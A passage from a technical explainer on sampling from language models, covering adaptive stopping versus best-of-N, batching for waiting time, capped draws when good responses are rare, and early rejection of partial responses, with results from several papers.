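1. Draw and score a minimum number of responses, keeping track of the best.
2. Fit the exponential curve described earlier to the exponentiated scores above the median. Its one parameter is the mean excess above the exponentiated median.
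3. Calculate a high and a low estimate of the mean excess. With n draws and an allowed chance of error δ, they are a fraction √(ln n · ln(1/δ)/n) above and below the fitted value.
4. Use the low estimate to find a benchmark score, the 99th percentile.
5. Convert scores to acceptance rates relative to the benchmark, using the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section.
6. Use the high estimate to calculate the fair cap for acceptance rates at cost c.
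7. If the best response's acceptance rate reaches the fair cap, return that response. Otherwise draw another and go back to step 2.

With δ = 0.05, the margin in step 3 is 37% after 100 draws and 21% after 400. A low estimate of the benchmark makes future responses seem more acceptable, and a high estimate of the mean excess makes them seem better, so both raise the fair cap.

With step 5, an accepted response is worth 1, so c is the cost of a draw divided by the value of an accepted response. If an accepted response is worth 5 cents and a draw costs 0.005 cents, c is 0.001. Using acceptance rates also means the search ends once a response reaches the estimated benchmark, since its rate is 1 and no later response can have a higher one.

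The variant with a target acceptance rate skips step 6, so it doesn't need a cost per sample. It also calculates the benchmark from the high estimate instead of the low one, because a benchmark that is too low would make the best response seem more acceptable than it is and end the search too early.

The experiments used 100 prompts from each of two datasets, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, making 1,600 combinations. For each combination, the researchers generated and scored 960 responses, then ran the stopping rules on 100 random orderings of the scores.

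The first experiment measured profit, defined as the acceptance rate minus the cost of the draws, at costs from 0.0002 to 0.002 per draw. The algorithm made more profit than the best fixed N for each language model in nearly all cases. This is a demanding comparison because the fixed N was chosen with knowledge of the results.

The second experiment compared the algorithm's best score on each prompt with that of best-of-N, given the same average number of draws, and counted ties as half a win. The algorithm won more than 54% of the time at most of the cost settings. If the percentiles were known, a threshold with p = 1/N would win about 60% of such comparisons for N = 10, and 61% for large N. A 54% win rate is therefore a bit less than half of the possible advantage over an even split. The algorithm did best when the cost per draw was low, probably in part because more draws allow better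 estimates.

The reported saving of 15% to 35% comes from the third experiment, which tested the target-rate variant, not the cost-based rule. For each target, the experiment compared the number of draws the variant made with the N that best-of-N needed to reach the same average acceptance rate. The variant made about 15% fewer draws for looser targets, starting at 0.75, and about 35% fewer for the strictest.

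The curve fit in step 2 depends on the units of the score. Jacobson and colleagues point out that if scores for a prompt differ only by hundredths, exponentiating them hardly changes their shape, and the fitted upper tail is far too heavy. A program would then overestimate the value of another draw and sample too much. This wasn't a serious problem in the original experiments, where the typical standard deviation within a prompt was between 0.63 and 0.97, but for a third reward model, ArmoRM, it was below 0.01. Dividing all scores by their typical standard deviation fixes the fit, and one sample of about a thousand scored responses is enough to estimate that deviation.

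### Other ways to decide when to stop

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, assume that the scores for each prompt are normally distributed with an unknown mean and standard deviation. The program draws three responses to get initial estimates. After each draw, it calculates how many estimated standard deviations the best score is above the estimated mean. It then uses a precomputed table to find the highest cost at which another draw would still be worthwhile, and stops if the actual cost, also in standard deviations, is at least that high.

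The table accounts for what future draws would reveal about the distribution, so the number of remaining draws matters. BEACON is slower to stop when more draws remain, whereas the fair cap for a known distribution stays the same until the end. The program also replaces scores below the estimated 1st percentile with the mean. Otherwise, one terrible response would raise the estimated standard deviation and prolong the search, even though it reveals little about how good the best responses are.

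Wan and colleagues compared BEACON, limited to 32 draws, with best-of-32. The mathematics results are average accuracies over three sets of competition problems. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model. All the results below use a 70-billion-parameter version of Nemotron as the reward model.

| Model and task | One response | Best-of-32 | BEACON | BEACON's mean draws |
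|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AlpacaEval | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini, mathematics | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |
| Grok-3-Mini, AlpacaEval | 82.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

BEACON made 51% to 88% fewer draws than best-of-32 and kept 81% to 96% of best-of-32's improvement over a single response. With a different reward model, Llama scored slightly higher on mathematics using BEACON than using best-of-32 (32.0% compared with 31.0%), though the difference may be due to chance. The savings exceed the theoretical limit of about one half because BEACON gave up some quality. A smaller fixed N would also have saved many draws at some loss of quality, so comparing BEACON with best-of-32 can't show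 how much of the saving comes from stopping adaptively.

Jacobson and colleagues describe two further methods. LAND, by Oostermeijer and Jones, learns a mixture of score distributions from calibration prompts and stops when the expected improvement from another response falls below a set cost. It chooses that cost to meet a target average number of draws, as an operator with a fixed budget would. Manvi and colleagues fine-tune a model to predict the chance that its response would beat or tie with another draw. Their program samples in batches of increasing size until the predicted chance exceeds a fixed threshold. Apart from ties, the prediction estimates the response's percentile, so a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a cost of 0.005 if the program draws one response at a time.

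### Waiting time

The cost of a draw can also include the time the user spends waiting. Suppose each draw costs 0.001 in percentile units and each round of waiting adds 0.02. Drawing one response at a time then costs 0.021 per draw, so the optimal threshold and the expected net value are both 0.795. Generating 31 responses at once and keeping the best requires only one round of waiting, and its expected net value is 0.918.

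If the distribution is known and the number of batches is unlimited, the best policy is to draw batches of a fixed size until the highest score reaches a fixed threshold. In this example, the batch size is about 23 and the threshold is the 92nd percentile, which gives a net value of 0.921. Adaptive stopping adds just 0.003 to the net value of one large batch.

Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches because they think more would keep users waiting too long. The program generates a first batch and records its best score and the time it took. A batch can be slow because the server is busy or because the prompt or responses are long. These causes usually persist, so the time for the first batch helps predict the time for the second.

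If the best response in the first batch is at percentile u, a second batch of N₂ responses is expected to raise the best percentile by

N₂/(N₂ + 1) − u + u^(N₂+1)/(N₂ + 1).

For N₂ = 1 this is (1 − u)²/2, the same expected improvement as before. The program subtracts the cost of the responses and of the predicted wait, finds the batch size with the highest net gain, and draws a batch of that size if the gain is positive.

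Suppose a response costs 0.001, a second of waiting costs 0.005, and a batch takes the same time whatever its size. If the first batch's best response is at the 90th percentile (0.90), the best size for a second batch is 27 responses. That batch is expected to raise the percentile by 0.066, and its responses cost 0.027. The remaining 0.039 equals the cost of waiting 7.8 seconds, so the program continues if the first batch took 5 seconds and stops if it took 10. If the best response is at the 95th percentile, the remainder equals the cost of waiting only 0.2 seconds, so the program stops in almost every case. In general, the program stops at a lower percentile when the first batch was slower.

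The program has to estimate u, the best response's percentile, from the scores in the first batch. The fitted exponential curve tends to put u too high, so the program draws too few second batches. Uncertainty about u also makes another draw more valuable, so correcting the average error isn't enough. If u is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, one more draw has an expected improvement of 0.00625, compared with 0.005 if u is certainly 0.9. Jacobson and colleagues therefore train a regression on other prompts to predict a whole distribution for u, and average the expected improvement over it.

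The tests used the same four language models and two datasets as *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N*, with ArmoRM as a third reward model. All the results are simulated. The scores came from stored pools, and the waiting times were random numbers with a mean of 5 seconds for a batch of 80. The table gives the saving in total cost, counting both draws and waiting, when quality matches best-of-40.

| Effect of batch size on waiting time | Cost of one second, in draws | Estimated percentiles, waiting time ignored when stopping | Estimated percentiles, waiting time used | Known percentiles, waiting time used |
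|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| None | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| None | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Partly proportional | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Partly proportional | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Fully proportional | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| Fully proportional | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

When waiting carries no penalty, the method saves 10.1% with estimated percentiles and 25.0% with known ones. Drawing one response at a time can save at most 48.75%. Restricting the program to two batches therefore loses about half of the possible saving, and estimating the percentiles loses more than half of the rest.

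If a batch takes the same time regardless of its size, waiting removes nearly all of the saving. A second batch adds 5 seconds on average, which at 10 draws per second counts as 50 draws, more than best-of-40 makes. If the time is proportional to batch size, as on a full server that generates responses one after another, splitting the work into two batches adds no waiting, so the saving returns. It can even exceed the saving when waiting isn't counted, because the program draws most of its second batches when the server is fast.

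The simulations favor the method because, in all the rows with a waiting cost, waiting times vary widely and the first batch's speed predicts the second's exactly. The advantage shrinks when times vary less or are harder to predict. Jacobson and colleagues also assume that few other users run such a program, so its decisions don't affect server load. They warn that two users with the same question could get answers of different quality, depending on when their requests arrive.

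### Who decides when to stop

These rules assume that whoever runs the sampler wants to avoid unnecessary draws. A company that charges for each model response has the opposite incentive. In *Strategic Self-Consistency*, Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study a provider that commits to a public stopping rule and shows the user every response it generated. They find that the provider can still draw more responses than the rule requires and produce a record that appears to follow it.

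Most of their results concern majority voting, in which a program samples several solutions and returns the most common answer. They simulated a dishonest provider with stored answers from small open models. On grade-school mathematics problems, the median number of extra solutions the provider could charge for was zero. On harder competition problems, the median was 3 to 5 and the mean was 70 to 101, because a few questions allowed hundreds or thousands of extra solutions. The provider has the most room to overcharge when the model's two most likely answers are almost equally common, as they often are on hard questions. These figures assume that the provider avoids detection by a statistical audit that checks each record and has at most a 10% chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider.

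Qiu and colleagues also tested a reward threshold, stopping at the first response that scored at least 1.25 times the median. Across the model families and datasets they tried, the provider could again add draws. An audit for this case would have to check whether the whole sequence of scores is plausible for independent draws, and they haven't yet developed one.

An auditor who combines records from many questions has a better chance of detecting repeated overcharging. For models with public weights, the provider could use secure hardware or cryptographic proofs to prove that it ran the computation as promised. Customers can control when sampling stops by running the loop themselves, requesting one response or batch at a time and scoring it with their own reward model. Charging a fixed price per returned answer would remove the provider's incentive to draw extra samples, but the provider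 would then gain by stopping too early.

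## When good responses are rare

The rarer good responses are, the more it costs to find one. The mean wait is 1/p draws, so it doubles whenever p halves. ("Good" here means only that a response reaches the threshold, and at very low p, scoring errors can account for many of the acceptances.) The slow runs lengthen by the same factor. The first k draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of success:

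k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is about 3/p when p is small.

| Acceptance probability p | Mean draws | Half of runs finish within about | 95% of runs finish within about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 70 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 |

If a response takes ten seconds and the program draws one at a time, 30,000 draws take about three and a half days.

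### What a run of failures shows

A long run of failures doesn't show that p is zero, but it does put an upper limit on p. If p is 0.0001, the first 3,000 draws all fail 74% of the time. If p is 0.001, they all fail only 5% of the time, so after 3,000 failures the operator can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.001. In general, the 95% limit after n failures is about 3/n. After 3,000 failures, the next success could still be 1,000 or more draws away on average, or it might never come.

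The same problem affects benchmarks. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) warns that with n samples per problem, a pass rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. At a pass rate of 1/n, the chance of seeing no success is 37%, and at a tenth of that rate it is 90%. The researchers therefore drew at least 16,384 samples per problem, then continued until they had 10 successes or 32,768 samples.

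Measuring a small p takes many more draws than finding one good response. The relative standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of successes, so 10 successes give an error of about 32%, and an error below 5% requires more than 400 successes. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) wanted that precision in *PosteriorBench* for rare and mostly unwanted behaviors, such as profanity or a sudden switch into Chinese. They drew 50 million short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for each of 20 prompts, and checked every response for seven behaviors. In 108 of the 140 prompt-behavior pairs, the behavior occurred at least 500 times, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The other 32 were too rare to measure this well even with 50 million draws.

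Estimating p as 1/m from the log of a run that stops at draw m gives values that are too high on average. When p is 0.1, these estimates average 0.26, because runs that succeed on the first or second draw contribute very large values. Pooling runs on the same prompt allows an unbiased estimate, (r − 1)/(N − 1), where r is the number of acceptances (at least 2) and N is the total number of draws.

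Sometimes good responses seem rare because the scoring is wrong. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems. Only one problem had all 10,000 answers marked wrong, and its answer key was incorrect. When a prompt never succeeds, it seems worth reading a few of the rejected responses before drawing more.

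### A few hard prompts can use most of the draws

Suppose 90% of prompts have p = 0.5, 9% have p = 0.01 and 1% have p = 0.0001. The mean number of draws per prompt is

0.9 · 2 + 0.09 · 100 + 0.01 · 10,000 = 1.8 + 9 + 100 = 110.8.

The hardest 1% of prompts uses 90% of the draws. An operator who looked only at the success rate of single draws, which is 45%, would estimate a mean of 2.2 draws per prompt, about a fiftieth of the true figure. This estimate is too low because it takes 1 over the average p, where p is the chance that a single draw for a given prompt succeeds, while the mean number of draws depends on the average of 1/p.

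A cap removes most of this cost and loses few successes.

| Cap K | Mean draws per prompt | Prompts with a good response | Draws per extra success, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 90.8% | – |
| 100 | 8.5 | 95.7% | 116 |
| 1,000 | 20.3 | 99.1% | 350 |
| 10,000 | 74.0 | 99.6% | 10,000 |
| None | 110.8 | 100% | 10,000 |

With a cap of 100, the program makes 8.5 draws per prompt instead of 111 and still succeeds on about 96% of prompts. Beyond a cap of 1,000, almost every additional success comes from the hardest group and takes 10,000 draws.

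Capping the number of draws makes sense because a prompt's difficulty isn't known in advance, and each failure makes it more likely that the prompt is hard. In this mixture, the first draw succeeds 45% of the time, but the chance that the next draw succeeds falls to 1.4% after 10 failures, 0.8% after 100, and 0.07% after 500.

The chance that the next draw succeeds falls with each failure, so the best cap is easy to find. The program should stop once that chance, multiplied by the number of draws a good response is worth, is less than one. If a good response is worth 1,000 draws, that happens after about 450 failures.

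### How much prompts differ in practice

Real prompts differ at least as much as the three invented groups above. Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had p = 0.0002, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. On harder mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% to 57%. Equal probabilities would have given practically 100%. A small number of fairly easy problems must account for most of the single-attempt successes, while many others have a p far below the average. None of the eight Pythia models solved any programming problem in 10,000 attempts.

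A model that does well on average can still have some problems it rarely solves. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 84 of the 128 grade-school problems in more than three quarters of its samples, but it solved 5 of them in less than a tenth. On the MATH problems, increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 raised its coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%.

The share of unsolved problems often falls as a power of k, roughly k^(−b), even though the chance of failure on any single problem falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain that easier problems get solved as draws accumulate, so the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones. They prove that if the density of p across problems is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the unsolved share falls as k^(−b) for large k. Under mild conditions the converse also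 holds, so a power law in the results implies a density of this form near zero.

The fitted exponent b was between 0.19 and 0.37 for seven Pythia models on MATH, and between 0.26 and 0.49 for six chat models that the experimenters tried to trick into answering harmful requests. With b = 0.3, ten times as many draws only halve the share of prompts without a success. The curve fitted to the largest Pythia model gives 87% coverage at 10,000 draws per problem. Reaching 99% would take about 11 million draws per problem, if the curve held that far.

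These models are old, and newer ones solve many of the problems on the first attempt, but the chance of success is still spread unevenly across problems. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Max on about 3,000 tasks involving scientific software. One attempt solved 22.8% of them and three attempts solved 27.9%. If every task had been equally likely to be solved, three attempts would have solved 54%. Two more attempts solved only 6.6% of the tasks that failed the first time, or a bit over 3% per attempt. In 20 of the 46 software families, the model solved no tasks in three attempts.

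Repetition helped more in *Blind Spots* (2026), which gave several models 32 attempts at each command-line task. On one benchmark, the small model Tmax-9B rose from 55.1% to 84.0%, and the larger GLM-5.2 from 72.8% to 92.0%. Tmax-9B may still be able to solve the remaining 16% of tasks, since 32 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 9% per attempt.

The extremes are even harder to interpret with fewer attempts. *Bank-World* (2026) gave frontier models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the model it calls Sol passed every attempt on 8 tasks and failed every attempt on 5. The corresponding counts were 6 and 8 for Opus, and 0 and 6 for Gemini. A task with eight failures could still have a p of 31%, and one with eight passes could have a p as low as 69%. The counts therefore show that tasks differ a lot, but give little information about how rare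 success is on the hard ones.

A low p can also come from formatting errors. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests whether models can produce random samples from a given distribution, and its program discards malformed outputs and tries again, up to five times. In the real-world category, Llama-3.2-1B needed at least one retry on 68.6% of calls, with a mean of 4.28 attempts per valid sample. If every call had the same 31.4% chance of a valid output, the mean would be 3.2, so some prompts probably fail much more often than others. GPT-5.4 almost never needed a retry in that category, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model than Llama-3.2-1B, needed one on 10.9% of calls in the text and code tasks.

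### When the mean wait is infinite

If a response to a given prompt meets the threshold with probability p, the mean number of samples needed across a set of prompts is the average of 1/p. When the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), this average is finite only if b is greater than 1, because it involves the integral of p^(b−2) near zero. All the values of b that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted are below 0.5. If those fits hold for arbitrarily hard prompts, threshold sampling without a cap needs an infinite number of samples on average.

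The mean number of draws can be infinite even when most runs are short. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then b = 1. Half of all runs finish on the first draw, and only 1 in 101 needs more than 100. But the chance of needing more than k draws is 1/(k + 1), and summing this over all k gives an infinite mean. With a cap of K draws, the mean is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 5.2 for K = 100 and 9.8 for K = 10,000.

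The cap matters more for smaller b. With b = 0.3, raising a large cap tenfold multiplies the mean number of draws by about five and halves the share of failures.

The case for an infinite mean rests on extrapolation. With 10,000 samples, a p below about 1 in 10,000 can't be measured, and the distribution of p in that region determines whether the mean is finite. Schaeffer and colleagues count how many problems fall below the resolution limit and fit a curve to the whole distribution, but the curve's shape below that limit is still an assumption. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, had no heavy tail, because it complied with every harmful request at least once within the sampling budget. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that benchmark designers create part of the pattern by choosing problems with a wide spread of difficulty, so an operator's own prompts may behave differently.

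For a finite list of prompts, the mean is finite unless p is exactly zero for some prompt. This can happen at a temperature of 0, where a model gives the same response every time (apart from small hardware effects), so p is either 0 or 1 and redrawing after a failure is pointless. It can also happen with samplers that exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which can make every good response impossible to draw.

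*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how p changes with temperature, typically using 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. It defines a question's hardness as the number of draws that gives a 63% chance of success, which is close to 1/p when p is small. For nearly every question, p either started at 1 at a temperature of 0 and declined, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then declined. The range of temperatures at which p was at least half its maximum narrowed as questions got harder, but only with the logarithm of hardness. A "hard prompt" is therefore hard for a particular model at a particular temperature, and an operator should check the temperature before concluding that a good response is out of reach.

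When many prompts are waiting, the order of the draws also matters. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of using a shared budget. The first solves each problem before moving on to the next. With this method, if b is below 1, which they describe as the more common case, the number of problems solved grows only as the budget to the power b. At b = 0.3, doubling the budget yields 23% more solved problems. The second method, Reset-and-Discard, makes one attempt at a problem, moves it to the back of the queue if the attempt fails, and drops it once solved.

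In the invented mixture, with 1,000 prompts and a limit of 8,500 draws, the first method would give about 150 successes because the program soon gets stuck on one of the hardest prompts. Reset-and-Discard would give about 957, the same as a cap of 100. Meir and colleagues prove that moving on after every failure is the best policy whatever the distribution of difficulty, and that with an endless supply of new problems, the mean number of draws per solved problem is finite. The method postpones hard prompts without reducing the number of draws they need, so it suits overnight batches much better than a user waiting for one particular answer.

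### What to return when the cap is reached

With a cap of 100 draws, 43 of every 1,000 prompts in the mixture end without a good response. Best-of-100 would find a good response equally often, but it would use 100 draws on every prompt and wouldn't identify the 43 bad responses. An operator can find the bad responses by comparing each winning score with τ, which amounts to adding a threshold.

A capped program knows when it has failed. Whether anyone else finds out depends on the fallback.

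Returning the best response so far hides the failure unless the program attaches a warning. This fallback is reasonable when scores are continuous and a near miss is still useful. If τ is 2.0, a summary that scores 1.9 may be adequate. On the hardest prompts, however, the best of 100 failed responses still falls short, even though it is at about the 99th percentile of what the base model writes. With a pass/fail test, all the failures tie, and the program would return code that has already failed the test.

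Abstaining makes the failure visible, and developers can use a list of the prompts that led to abstentions to find where the model or the score needs work. The list doesn't show which prompts would still fail with more draws. In the mixture, 77% of the abstentions at a cap of 100 are on prompts with p = 0.01, where another few hundred draws would probably produce a response that meets the threshold.

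Some users can also get a high rate of abstentions even when the overall rate is low. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored 27.9% of a set of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English. A filter built on such a score could reject more responses in African-American English, and users who want those responses would get more abstentions.

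The program can instead pass the prompt to a stronger model or a person. The user gets an answer, but can't tell that the first model failed unless the program displays a notice. Because the answer doesn't come from the base model's distribution, there is no longer a limit on how much more likely a harmful response can become. The cap now determines how many prompts the second model or the person has to handle. In the mixture, the program passes on 43 prompts in 1,000 with a cap of 100, and 92 with a cap of 10. Passing prompts on helps less if the second model fails on the same prompts as the first.

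The remaining option is the ε rule mentioned earlier, which accepts each failing response with a small probability ε. The mean wait is at most 1/ε, which is 100 million draws for ε = 10^−8. A larger ε makes the wait practical but accepts more failing responses. At ε = 0.01, the mean wait is at most 100 draws, but half of the accepted responses to prompts with p = 0.01 are below the threshold. So are 1% of those to easy prompts, where one more draw would usually have succeeded, which makes the rule more wasteful than an ordinary cap on the number of draws.

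The ε rule is mainly useful in theory, where it limits the rise in loss per token. On long texts, that limit is so low that the loss may not reveal what a filter does. Welbl and colleagues point out that the loss would barely rise even if a classifier rejected every text that mentions female actors, so a small rise doesn't show that a filter treats all topics alike.

### An early test with at most four draws

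In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested a toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.01 and a cap of only four draws. A classifier based on BERT, a smaller language model, scored the responses from the base model, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

As measured by Perspective API, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts, but only to 0.31 on toxic ones. If all the prompts in a group were alike, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from 2.3% to 0.2% on non-toxic prompts and from 7.8% to 1.5% on toxic ones, an elevenfold reduction compared with a fivefold one.

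The low cap is a likely reason for the difference. After a toxic prompt, fewer continuations score below 0.01, so more runs use up their four draws and return a continuation that missed the threshold. Disagreement between the two classifiers could also contribute, since a continuation that the BERT classifier accepts can still get a high score from Perspective API.

The same filter gave less toxic output when the base model was less toxic. Welbl and colleagues trained another model on only the least toxic 22% of the original documents. Its toxicity figure on toxic prompts was 0.41 without the filter and 0.08 with it. However, the restricted training left the model predicting ordinary text only about as well as a model a third of its size.

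Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity on average, but they often disagreed with Perspective API about the continuations it scored as most toxic. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per method. The raters judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the filtering became stronger. After the strongest filtering, most of the texts Perspective API flagged were false positives, and many of them simply mentioned an identity term such as "gay".

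This disagreement was mostly with Perspective API, which judged the results, rather than with the BERT classifier, which filtered them. For the output of the four-draw filter, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.35 for Perspective API and 0.62 for the BERT classifier. For unfiltered output, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.59. The remaining rates of 0.05 and 0.31 therefore probably overstate how much toxic text a human reader would have found.

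## Reducing the number of full responses needed

When good responses are rare, threshold sampling uses nearly all its computation to generate complete responses that it discards. A program can reduce this waste by rejecting responses before they are complete, or by sampling from a distribution in which good responses are more common. Either change can save a lot of computation, but it usually also changes which good responses the program returns.

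### Judging unfinished responses

Suppose a response has four segments, each segment passes a check with probability 0.1 regardless of the earlier ones, and the response is good only if all four pass. A complete response is then good with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so a program that judges only whole responses needs 10,000 of them on average, or 40,000 segments, to find a good one. If the program instead checks each segment as soon as the model has written it and redraws only the segments that fail, each position takes 10 draws on average. The whole response then takes 40 segments on average, as much text as ten full responses.

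Most of this saving comes from keeping the segments that passed. A program that stopped at the first failed segment and restarted the response would still need 10,000 drafts on average. Most drafts would end after one segment, so it would generate about 11,000 segments in total.

The saving from checking partial responses can grow exponentially with length. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at each of D positions, when the only good string is all zeros. Sampling whole strings until one is good takes D · 2^D tokens on average, while checking each token and resampling the wrong ones takes 2D. For D = 20, that is about 21 million tokens compared with 40.

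### How early rejection changes the result

If a program starts again from the beginning after a failed check, it is doing ordinary threshold sampling with a stricter test, so the responses that pass every check keep their relative odds. Those odds may change if the program keeps the text it has already accepted.

Let V be the chance that the base model, continuing from a piece of unfinished text, ends with a response that reaches the threshold. To sample exactly from the restricted distribution one segment at a time, the program must choose each segment with probability proportional to its base-model probability times the V of the text up to and including that segment. A pass/fail check on segments in effect replaces V with 1 or 0. Sampling is still exact in the four-segment example because all accepted beginnings of the same length have the same V.

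V usually differs, and then even a perfect check distorts the result. Botta and colleagues prove this with strings of 0s and 1s that must contain at least one 0. Seven of the eight strings of length three are valid, and sampling whole strings and rejecting the invalid one returns each valid string with probability 1/7. A token-by-token check accepts anything in the first two positions, since a 0 could still follow. After 11, it forces a 0, so the program returns 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 1/8.

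The distortion is worse when an early segment's score doesn't predict the score of the whole. Suppose a fifth of the base model's summaries open with a striking claim and the rest open plainly. The striking openings score well on their own, but only 5% of them lead to a summary that reaches the threshold, compared with 20% of the plain ones. Out of 100 summaries, 17 reach the threshold, and a program that rejects plain openings loses 16 of them. The chance that a completed summary passes also falls from 17% to 5%, so the program has to complete more summaries for each one it accepts.

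### Two methods from 2024

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* applies a threshold to segments of varying length. The program ends a segment when the language model's prediction of the next token becomes uncertain, since predictions tend to be more certain within a unit of meaning than at the start of a new one. The reward model then scores the whole text so far. If the program rejects the segment, the language model generates another from the same point. The threshold starts slightly above the score of the prompt alone and rises steadily toward the operator's target score for the finished response, because longer partial responses tend to score higher.

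The method uses a reward model trained on complete responses to score incomplete ones. Its developers found that scores at these natural breaks correlated better with final scores than scores at fixed intervals did, and they treat such a score as an estimate of the expected final score. With a threshold, however, what matters is the probability that the final score reaches τ. Two beginnings with the same expected score can have very different chances of reaching a high τ if final scores vary more for one than for the other.

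With the older Llama 7B model, the segment method took 76 minutes to generate 100 responses, compared with 224 minutes for rejection sampling on whole responses. With Mistral 7B, the times were 48 and 176 minutes. The Llama comparison probably depends on a cap on responses per prompt, because whole-response sampling drew an average of 19.95, nearly the same number as best-of-20. The quality figures also call for caution, because with Mistral the segment method's average score was much higher from the reward model that guided the sampling (12.49 compared with 7.19) but only slightly higher from GPT-4 (7.65 compared with 7.49).

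Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, reject unfinished responses by rank instead of by a fixed score:

1. Start so many responses at once, perhaps 5,000, that the graphics processor (GPU) would run out of memory before finishing them.
2. When memory is nearly full, score all the unfinished responses.
3. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction, such as half, and continue the rest.
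4. Repeat until every remaining response is complete, and return the one with the highest score.

This method is best-of-N with early rejection, since whether each draft survives depends on the others. Ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward this method achieved on one, in the most favorable combination of models. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter responses leave fewer chances to reject drafts early.

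In one of their examples, they drew 1,000 responses to a prompt and scored each after 256 tokens. The response that ended up best scored 2.92 at that point, so stopping every response below 2.92 would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still kept the best one. This figure depends on hindsight, because nobody knows the right cutoff before the responses are complete, and score levels differ between prompts.

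Choosing how many tokens to generate before scoring a partial response involves a tradeoff. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found a correlation between partial and full rewards of about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.90 after 64. If the scores were normally distributed, the partial score would put about 22% of pairs in the wrong order after 32 tokens and no more than 14% after 64. Waiting for 64 tokens gave higher accuracy and used less computation, because the program completed fewer poor candidates.

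### Rejecting single steps of reasoning

*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a fixed threshold to each step of a mathematical solution. The model that writes the steps also scores them, using a small set of added weights. If a step scores below the threshold, the program discards it and draws another from the same point. After a set number of attempts at one position, it keeps the highest-scoring step, and after a set number of rejections in the whole solution, it accepts every further step.

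The hard part is identifying the bad steps. For pass/fail answers, V can be estimated by having the model finish the solution many times and taking the fraction of correct answers. In one solution, V fell from 0.89 to 0.19, but no single step's drop was statistically significant. Detecting a typical change of 0.05 would take about 1,600 continuations both before and after the step. Xiong and colleagues therefore label a step as bad when V has clearly fallen below a set fraction of its value at the start of the problem, and they leave later steps out of the training data.

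Bad steps also seem to be uncommon. Among 27 alternatives for one step, the median V was 0.94, and only two were at 0.5 or below. Rejecting a few steps can therefore give much of the benefit with little extra computation. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems and the number of generated tokens relative to a single solution. The last two columns describe the best method for each model among those that generate several complete solutions.

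| Model | One solution | Step rejection | Tokens | Best method with full solutions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 64.6% | 1.21× | 65.1% | 8.24× |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 30.5% | 1.40× | 32.5% | 8.06× |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 66.8% | 1.28× | 70.6% | 7.34× |

Rejecting steps at random changed accuracy by 0, −4.2 and +3.6 points on the three models. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise, but the trained scorer's gains of 5.4 to 10.1 points are larger.

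### Backtracking

Redrawing the latest piece of text doesn't help if the mistake came earlier. A program can then erase more than it has just written. The method of Botta and colleagues checks the text after every token:

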